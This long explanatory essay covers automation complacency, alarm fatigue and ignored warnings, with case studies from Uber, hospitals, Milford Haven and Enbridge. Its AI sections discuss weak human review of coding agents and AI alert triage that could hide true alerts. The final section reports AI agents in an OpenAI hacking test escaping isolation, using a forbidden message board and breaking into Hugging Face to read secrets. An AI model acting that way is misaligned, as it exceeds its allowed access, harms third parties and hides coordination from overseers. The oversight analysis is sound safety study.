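About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert for the pedestrian came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had effectively asked her to find the hazard herself, although on most trips she had no reason to look for one. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

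The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency.

Watching television at the wheel can reasonably be called misconduct, since Uber prohibited phone use and Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching video. But Uber had reason to expect it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number could easily have been higher, because these reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before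 the crash.

Uber had also begun sending drivers out alone. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. Its rules required a break after four and a half hours of sustained driving, nine times the half hour that Bainbridge considered the limit for watching a display on which little happens. A city street is more eventful than such a display, but the crash happened after only 39 minutes on public roads.

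After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. It also changed the frequency of its own radars to prevent interference with Volvo's emergency braking, and kept that braking on.

### People overseeing AI agents

Many people now supervise AI agents that write and run code. Unlike someone watching a road, a reviewer can usually take as long as necessary before accepting the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise these agents.

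The study's 36 participants each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it made a visible mistake that caused the automated checks to fail. In the other two, it made a silent mistake that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

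Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent mistakes with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few participants had stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this mistake, because the balance should come to zero, but testing a canceled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in 35 cases, recognized what it meant in 30, and fixed the mistake in 26. They fixed two more mistakes without a targeted test.

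Programming skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed about 17 percent of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent mistakes in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results from the first.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, but the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The researchers call the result suggestive.

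The experiment is better evidence that checking is difficult than that people become complacent. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had little chance to get used to reliable automation. The experiment also didn't include a comparison group reviewing a human colleague's code, and that group might have missed just as much.

The evidence for complacency comes mainly from interviews the researchers held beforehand with 12 regular AI users. One said they checked the system's work at first, then decided to "let it do it" once it was doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. These accounts closely match the findings of older research on automation, but the interviewees were recalling their own habits, and nobody measured how many errors they missed as a result.

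Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities people need to oversee them. They point out that agents produce more material than people can meaningfully review, and that users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite other researchers' finding that experienced developers rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

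Much of this position paper's argument extends research on earlier kinds of automation to AI agents, more convincingly for some effects than for others. A programmer who stops writing code will probably lose some skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The half-hour limit on watching a display applies less well to programmers, because they can review an agent's work the next morning. When an agent is deleting files or sending money, review can't wait, and supervising it is closer to the operator's job in Tempe.

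Replacing the human watcher with an AI model avoids boredom, but the model can miss dangers it wasn't asked to look for. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, the models reported the dangerous finding in between 8 and 53 percent of cases, depending on the model.

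People do something similar. Shin cites an earlier experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. Shin suggests that a model's omissions and a human supervisor's complacency could compound each other, but did not test any human supervisors. In a separate trial with 24 cases, a second AI model told to look for anything important restored every finding the first had left out.

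## False alarms, alarm floods and lost trust in alarms

People stop answering alarms that are nearly always false or need no action, just as they stop checking automation that is nearly always right. A caretaker who has answered a boiler alarm on thirty nights and found nothing wrong each time may well stay in bed the next time it sounds. Designers could make alarms go off less often, but they have good reasons for making them sensitive.

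### Where to set the limit

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the choice a designer faces in setting the limit at which an alarm goes off. Readings from safe and dangerous conditions overlap, so wherever the designer puts the limit, some dangerous readings fall below it (misses) and some safe readings rise above it (false alarms).

Suppose an alarm system's readings of water temperature average 70°C in a healthy boiler and 82°C in one with a stuck thermostat. In both cases the readings form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4°C.

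| Alarm limit | Faults missed | False alarms on a healthy boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 31% | 0.6% |
| 78°C | 16% | 2.3% |
| 76°C | 7% | 7% |
| 74°C | 2.3% | 16% |
| 72°C | 0.6% | 31% |

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better measurement reduces both. In the theory, the quality of the measurement is its sensitivity, d′, which is the number of standard deviations between the two averages. Here d′ is 12 ÷ 4 = 3.

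The best limit depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. If a share *p* of checks finds a fault, a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the total cost is lowest when the limit in °C is

76 + (4 ÷ 3) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* ÷ *pM*].

The 76 is the midpoint between the two averages, and 4 ÷ 3 is the standard deviation divided by d′. If a fault is present at one check in 1,000, a false alarm wastes $10 and a miss costs $10,000, the best limit is 76°C. If a miss could burst the boiler and cost $200,000, the best limit falls to 72°C, and the alarm goes off in almost a third of checks on a healthy boiler.

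Makers of hospital monitors choose such settings on purpose, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. They probably go further than the formula would, because people may blame them for a missed emergency, while nurses have to deal with the false alarms.

The formula also counts only $10 of wasted time for each false alarm. If false alarms make the caretaker slower to respond to the next true alarm, each one costs more than $10, and 72°C is too low.

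### Rare hazards

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose it catches 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of safe checks, and one check in 10,000 is hazardous. In a million checks:

- 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the detector gives a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in a hundred. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. Catching every hazard would raise it from 0.98 to just 0.99 percent, because the false alarms come from the huge number of checks made when there is no hazard.

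Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that it is common for only a small proportion of warnings to be true, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict limits. The same detector misses only one hazard in almost 990,000 silent checks, but the operator gets no credit for the silence and has to respond to every alarm.

The number of alarms in a plant adds to the problem. If a control room has 3,000 alarms and each one goes off falsely once a month, the operator gets about 100 false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes. An engineer who examined any one of those alarms would probably think its false alarm rate was acceptable.

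### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People answer alarms roughly as often as they expect them to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

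Matching is an odd strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student answers a random quarter of them, the student makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for ignoring every alarm. If missing a hazard is much worse than answering a false alarm, the student should answer them all. Matching may be a compromise by people who don't trust an alarm but feel uneasy about ignoring it.

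A later set of experiments found more people at the extremes. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80 percent of bad containers and gave a false alarm on 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied the proportion of bad containers so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true.

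In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10 percent of alarms were true, participants answered about 16 percent of all alarms by the second half of the session. When 70 or 90 percent were true, they answered almost all. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Ignoring alarms was a sensible way to earn money in the experiment because missing a bad container and needlessly reworking a good one carried the same penalty. It also left more time for the arithmetic.

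With real hazards, the penalties for a missed hazard and a wasted trip are rarely so equal. If a detector is right once in a hundred alarms, answering every alarm is worthwhile whenever a missed hazard does more than about 100 times as much harm as a wasted trip, which a burst boiler easily does. The caretaker may weigh the two differently, though, because he or she loses sleep to protect a boiler that belongs to the landlord.

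In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look at a heat image of the container before deciding. The image was always correct, but using it took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment made the check almost twice as long, which changed little. A fourth added another task, which did affect how people responded.

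This is encouraging for designers, since it suggests that people will put up with many false alarms if they can check them quickly and reliably. But Manzey and colleagues tested students for less than an hour, with an alarm or an all-clear about every ten seconds. A nurse has to walk to another room to check an alarm, and may have done so for years.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" when people respond slowly, or not at all, after long exposure to alarms that needed no action. In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had given several alarms for a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

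Drew, Harris and colleagues counted every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). They recorded 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, because the hospital allowed only the alarms it considered clinically important to sound. Even so, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

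Four nurse scientists then examined the 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The share ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97 percent for a type of slow rhythm. The overall figure needs some caution because a single patient supplied 45 percent of the alarms. That patient's heartbeat produced a weak electrical signal in most of the leads, and the monitor undercounted the beats.

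Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 of the true alarms came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. A nurse who had learned from experience not to expect an emergency when these alarms sounded would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, three of whom had orders not to resuscitate.

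Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), studied whether alarms that need no action affect nurses' behavior. They filmed 36 nurses in patients' rooms at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. In the intensive care unit, 76 percent of alarms about a patient's condition were technically correct, but only 13 percent needed any action. On the general ward, the figures were 39 percent and 1 percent.

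The researchers then timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped these alarms by how many useless alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Useless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
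|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response became much slower as useless alarms accumulated. On the ward, the median response time barely changed, but the slowest response times increased from less than half an hour to more than an hour.

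These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but do not prove it. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, and the two groups with 80 or more useless alarms contained only 27 and 58 potentially critical alarms. A nurse may also have reasonably waited because she knew that a particular child kept kicking off a sensor. Nurses had little help telling a loose sensor from a real problem at a distance, because the text message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

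In a follow-up study at the same hospital, the average response took more than ten minutes and fewer than 1 percent of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US government patient safety site. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses answered alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. Response times also rose by 15 percent with each hour of the shift. Bonafide's team suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than the number in the last couple of hours; if so, a few quiet hours would not restore a nurse's trust in the alarms.

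### The Milford Haven explosion

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, even when none of them are false. When a pump stops in a chemical plant, the flow falls, the pressure drops, a tank downstream runs low and a reactor warms up, and each of these changes may set off its own alarm. Floods like this happen when the operator has the least time to read alarms.

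This happened at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on Sunday, July 24, 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying them. Operators shut down all the units of the neighboring cracking company except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

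A valve at the outlet of one vessel had jammed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to a flame where it burns off safely. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited about 110 meters away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

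The full investigation found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they had divided the alarms equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each one. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process, so they could not easily see that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might not have saved the plant, because the display would still have shown the valve as open. In the several hours before that, a clear picture of the vessel could have led the operators to the blockage. HSE lists other failures, including poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for safety, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

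In the accident, the operators had hundreds of alarms but lacked an effective warning of the most important danger. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' lessons include limiting the total number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor, but also having critical high-level alarms on flare drums so that liquid is removed before it overflows.

### Limits on alarm rates

After Milford Haven, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems called EEMUA 191. It gives benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle.

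| Situation | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | One every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
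| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

The industrial alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 treat an average of one alarm every 10 minutes as very likely acceptable and two every 10 minutes as about the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in 10 minutes. A plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

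At Milford Haven, each operator's share was 125 alarms per 10 minutes. The Washington subway's control center averaged about eight per 10 minutes, though several people shared them. A nurse with two patients in the San Francisco units would have heard between two and three while also doing other work, and even that rate is above the manageable limit in the industrial standards.

These limits help identify an overloaded control room, but they measure only the number of alarms. A plant can meet the target of one alarm every 10 minutes even if all of its alarms are false. It can also meet the target by deleting alarms that operators need.

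### Alarm rationalization

The standards therefore combine the limits with a method called alarm rationalization. A team of engineers and operators reviews every alarm in the plant and asks what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how much time they have to do it. If the operator has nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. The team gives each remaining alarm a limit and a priority, based on how serious the consequences are and how soon they will occur. It records the reasons so that anyone who later wants to change an alarm can see what it was for.

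The team can also remove repeated alarms without removing the warning. If a reading hovers around the limit, a deadband stops the alarm from going off again until the reading has moved clearly back into the normal range. A delay stops the alarm from going off when a reading passes the limit for only a few seconds. Engineers can program the system to suppress alarms that follow from a known event, such as the low-flow alarm for a pump that the operator has just switched off.

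This process would probably have eliminated several of the alarms in the San Francisco study. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the monitor's upper limit was 130. Over the patient's six-day stay, the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the repeated rhythm alarm to a silent message.

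The hospital had also caused some of the unnecessary noise itself by making audible an alarm that the manufacturer had supplied as a silent message. The alarm, for an abnormal heart rhythm called accelerated ventricular rhythm, sounded 4,361 times in the month. Guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm, 95 percent of the alarms were false, and none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

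### Whether tuning solves the problem

These examples support the objection that false alarms result mainly from careless settings. On this view, if hospitals and plants tuned their alarms properly, people would trust them again and wouldn't need to give up on warnings.

Tuning can remove many alarms. In the one San Francisco unit that monitored for signs of poor blood supply to the heart, 91 percent of alarms for this condition lasted no more than a minute, too short to meet the usual criterion for diagnosing it. Delaying each alarm by one minute would have cut them from about 200 a day to about 17. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue* found that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

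Delays carry a risk, however. A short alarm can still reflect a real drop in a baby's oxygen, although *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* treats the high number of short alarms as a sign that many were unwarranted. In San Francisco, a 30-second delay on the ventricular tachycardia alarm would have silenced the alarms for most of the brief episodes, but also delayed the warnings for the 12 life-threatening episodes.

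When hazards are rare, an engineer has to raise the limit further to make alarms reliable, so the detector misses a larger share of hazards. The detector that catches 99 percent of hazards is right only once in a hundred alarms. If its readings follow bell curves like the boiler's, raising the limit until half of its alarms are true will reduce the share of hazards it catches to about 81 percent.

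The less sensitive detector could still prevent more accidents. If operators answer alarms in proportion to how often they are true, as most of Bliss's students did, they will answer about 1 percent of the original detector's alarms and half of the new one's. They will then deal with about 1 percent of hazards using the original detector and 40 percent using the new one. But if operators answer every alarm, the original detector is clearly better. The right limit therefore depends on how operators respond to alarms, which the designer usually doesn't know.

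A second, independent measurement offers a better trade-off. Suppose the alarm sounds only if two detectors agree, and each catches 99 percent of hazards and falsely signals a hazard in 1 percent of safe checks. Together they catch 98 percent of hazards, and about half of the alarms are true. But it is hard to find measurements that do not go wrong together. In one false alarm that Drew and colleagues describe, a patient's movement, probably from brushing teeth, made the signals from six of the seven heart leads look like a deadly rhythm. The blood pressure reading was unaffected and could have exposed the mistake, but the breathing signal had picked up the same interference and would not have helped.

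Trials of alarm reduction have had good but limited results. In a pilot on a cardiac ward, Boston Medical Center widened heart rate limits and removed audible alarms that needed no action. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the hospital reported no harm from missed alarms. This shows that a hospital can remove most audible alarms without an obvious disaster, but a short pilot cannot rule out rare harm. If the new settings caused one extra death in every 5,000 patients, a ward that treated a few hundred would most likely see none.

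Training achieves less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 47 percent afterwards. They still responded ineffectively to more than half, for example by silencing an alarm without looking for the cause.

Staff who suppress alarms can also hide the failure of the monitor itself. On the San Francisco monitors, electrical noise in the heart signal first produced a silent "Artifact" message, which appeared more than half a million times in the month. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped detecting abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounded an alarm. A hospital could reasonably hide the message, but suppressing the alarm would leave a patient unmonitored without anyone knowing.

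Tuning alarms is well worth doing, and many of the nuisance alarms in hospitals seem avoidable. But even a well-tuned alarm for a rare hazard can still be false most of the time, and tuning does little about a flood in which most of the alarms are true.

### Security alerts and the oversight of AI

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of security operations centers, where analysts watch company networks for intruders. Teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They could not deal with 67 percent of them, or about 3,000 a day, and considered 83 percent false. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells threat detection software and has an interest in showing that existing alerts are poor, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion.

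Analysts cope by learning which types of alert usually have an innocent explanation and ignoring them. Nurses do something similar, but an intruder, unlike a disease, can exploit this habit. An intruder who knows which alerts a company ignores can try to set off only those, or can set off thousands of others as a distraction.

Companies increasingly use AI agents to investigate alerts and write out their reasoning for a person to review. Conklin and colleagues argue that this shifts the overload from the alerts to the explanations, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The explanations are also a less reliable check than the heat images in Manzey's experiment, which were always correct. A model's written reasoning often does not match the process that produced its answer, so an analyst who checks an alert only against the AI's explanation may not notice that both are wrong.

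Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to what the operator can handle. Their example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons while watching a security display for almost a thousand networked devices. The display mixes signs of a serious intrusion with notices about outdated printer software. Some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others will never clear because of the way the system was installed.

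The proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often it has changed course. It would also estimate the risk of a cyberattack, partly from whether the submarine is connected to outside networks. When the technician is busy, AI would handle and log more of the low-value alerts. It would show the riskiest ones to the technician or, if communications allow, send them to specialists on shore. When the risk of an attack rises, more alerts would reach the technician, even at busy times.

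This is sensible in principle, but it lets the AI hide a true alert. Conklin and colleagues also include the volume of alerts in their estimate of how much the technician can handle, even though they warn that an adversary could influence that volume. An attacker who created enough alerts might therefore cause the system to show the technician fewer of them.

They have not tested the system and call the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis. To guard against hidden mistakes, they would log every alert the AI handles and require people to review a sample regularly. These reviews would be more likely to reveal a repeated error than to catch a particular intruder. If the AI hid 4,000 alerts a day, two of them real, and a person reviewed 100 at random each day, a real one would turn up about once every 20 days.

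## Warnings that were read and did not stop the operation

People can read an alarm promptly, discuss it for hours, and still leave the machine running. Staff may have explained the alarm as harmless so often that they no longer test that explanation. Managers may want the operation to keep going. Each team may know only part of the problem, or nobody may be sure who has the authority to stop the operation. Several of these causes contributed to an oil spill in Michigan in 2010 and a break-in by AI agents in 2026.

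### The Marshall pipeline rupture

On the evening of July 25, 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, split open along more than six feet of its length. Alarms appeared in the company's control center within seconds, but the staff took more than 17 hours to realize the pipe had broken, and they restarted the pipeline twice in that time. The main account is the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

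The pipeline, Line 6B, ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and operators controlled it from Edmonton, in western Canada. It broke at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of a planned shutdown that was due to last ten hours. The pumping station at Marshall shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost at once. By 6:03 the leak-detection software, which compares expected flow with flow-meter readings, had also raised a severe alarm, indicating the largest class of leak.

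Enbridge employed analysts to interpret the software's alarms. The analyst on duty blamed the alarms on column separation, a bubble of vapor that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low, usually where the ground rises. Operators can fix column separation by pumping in more oil until the pressure returns. A rupture produces similar readings, but pumping into a ruptured pipe pushes more oil out through the hole.

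The leak alarm soon cleared, as these alarms do whenever the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. A new shift arrived at about 8 p.m. Enbridge did not require a written record of the shift handover. The new operator and one of the new shift leads later said that nobody had mentioned the alarms.

The operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the first leak alarm came eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. Enbridge's rules required staff to shut down a line if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. A shift lead instead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and estimated that the line needed about 20 minutes to fill. Staff pumped for an hour, and by the end they were sending in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062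 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague at Sarnia that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who saw the same two possibilities. The analyst called the alarms "false" because the software was unreliable when a pipe contained column separation. This reasoning was nearly circular, since the software was also the analyst's main evidence for column separation, and a large loss of oil would produce the same reading. The supervisor told them to try again.

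The Sarnia operator told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst about a possible leak, but that the analyst dismissed the idea and he had other problems to deal with that morning. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52, and the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. The operator in Edmonton said, "Something about this feels wrong," just before going home.

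An operator on the next shift found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop in the records. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think it was necessary. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in such good weather somebody would have noticed a rupture. He was willing to let the control center start the line a third time. An hour later, a gas company employee phoned to report oil in a creek, and the control center closed the valves within about a minute.

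The pipe released about 843,000 gallons of oil, and Enbridge had pumped in 81 percent of that during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. Two years later, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million and was still going on.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's boosters on several earlier flights, and each safe return made it easier for engineers to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually accepts what it once treated as a warning under its own standards.

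A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of the first 24 all returning safely.

The NTSB applied Vaughan's finding to Enbridge. Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, which the same control center mistook for column separation and faulty instruments. Staff pumped for more than an hour, and the pipe spilled 1.7 million gallons. The rule was meant to limit the damage an operator could do by guessing wrong. By 2010, according to one operator, staff were used to exceeding it. Extra pumping often restored the pressure, so each exception probably made the next one seem safer.

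At the average pumping rate, following the rule and stopping each restart after ten minutes would have prevented more than 60 percent of the spill. Another Enbridge procedure required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls after three signs of a leak, and the operators had those signs within about five minutes of the rupture. Canada's National Energy Board, another of Enbridge's regulators, also noted that the company had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and had not followed approved procedures.

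The staff had also become used to attributing leak alarms to column separation. One analyst estimated that it accounted for three in every five calls about the alarms. Few of the operators and shift leads involved had experienced a rupture, and the simulators they trained on did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms.

But column separation, the usual explanation, did not fit this stretch of pipe. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The ground there is fairly flat, rising at most about 100 feet before the next pumping station. The control center had the elevation profile and the alarm history, but the NTSB found that the operators checked neither to rule out a leak.

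### Who had the authority to stop?

Many companies give workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job they think is dangerous. Enbridge's operators had a similar right to stop the flow of oil without fear of punishment. The operator on the night shift shut the line down twice, but nobody declared a leak, which would have kept it shut.

In practice, the decision to start the line had shifted to the analyst. The control center waited for an analyst to call each alarm "valid" or "false". After a valid alarm, a supervisor or regional manager had to approve any restart, but a false alarm required no approval. Neither word appeared in the analysts' instructions, which left the decision to start the line with the operator. The analyst told investigators that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. The control center and the analyst therefore each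 had some reason to believe that the other was making the decision.

The supervisor could have settled the matter but, in the NTSB's judgment, lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst. The investigators compared this to a 1990 accident at Detroit's airport, where a captain just back from a long absence let the first officer navigate on the ground. The first officer unknowingly guided the plane onto an active runway, and another plane hit it.

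The right to stop an operation is much less useful when the person using it must first prove that something is wrong. By 7 a.m. an operator who suspected a leak would have had to contradict a specialist, two shift leads and a supervisor. Enbridge could instead have required the line to stay shut until somebody had ruled out a leak. The NTSB criticized the company's procedures for not ensuring this.

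### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, but the agents got past this isolation. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the sequence of warnings and decisions.

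| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no wider response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects systematic probing of the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
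| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of a shared internal service, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | They take the service offline, rebuild it and fix the weaknesses they know about |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | The report mentions no alert | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
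| July 19 | At 12:03 UTC the monitoring tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | At 17:37 UTC responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Responders find evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | They inform Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The alert on July 19 came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, the company might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done. In the five and a half hours after the alert, before any runs were stopped, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

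The June 27 warning most resembles the first leak alarm at Marshall. OpenAI's responders read it, investigated and correctly identified the test that had caused it. They also found that the agents were using a message board. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One plausible explanation is that probing a network looks normal in a test of hacking ability, just as column separation looked normal to Enbridge's analysts. But the agents were supposed to work separately and in isolation, and a shared message board was inconsistent with both conditions.

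This is not enough to establish normalization of deviance, because the report does not describe earlier, similar alerts that staff first treated as serious and later came to accept.

### Knowledge split between teams

By July 5, at least two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board: the internal team in May and the responders in June. OpenAI acknowledges that neither the board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident.

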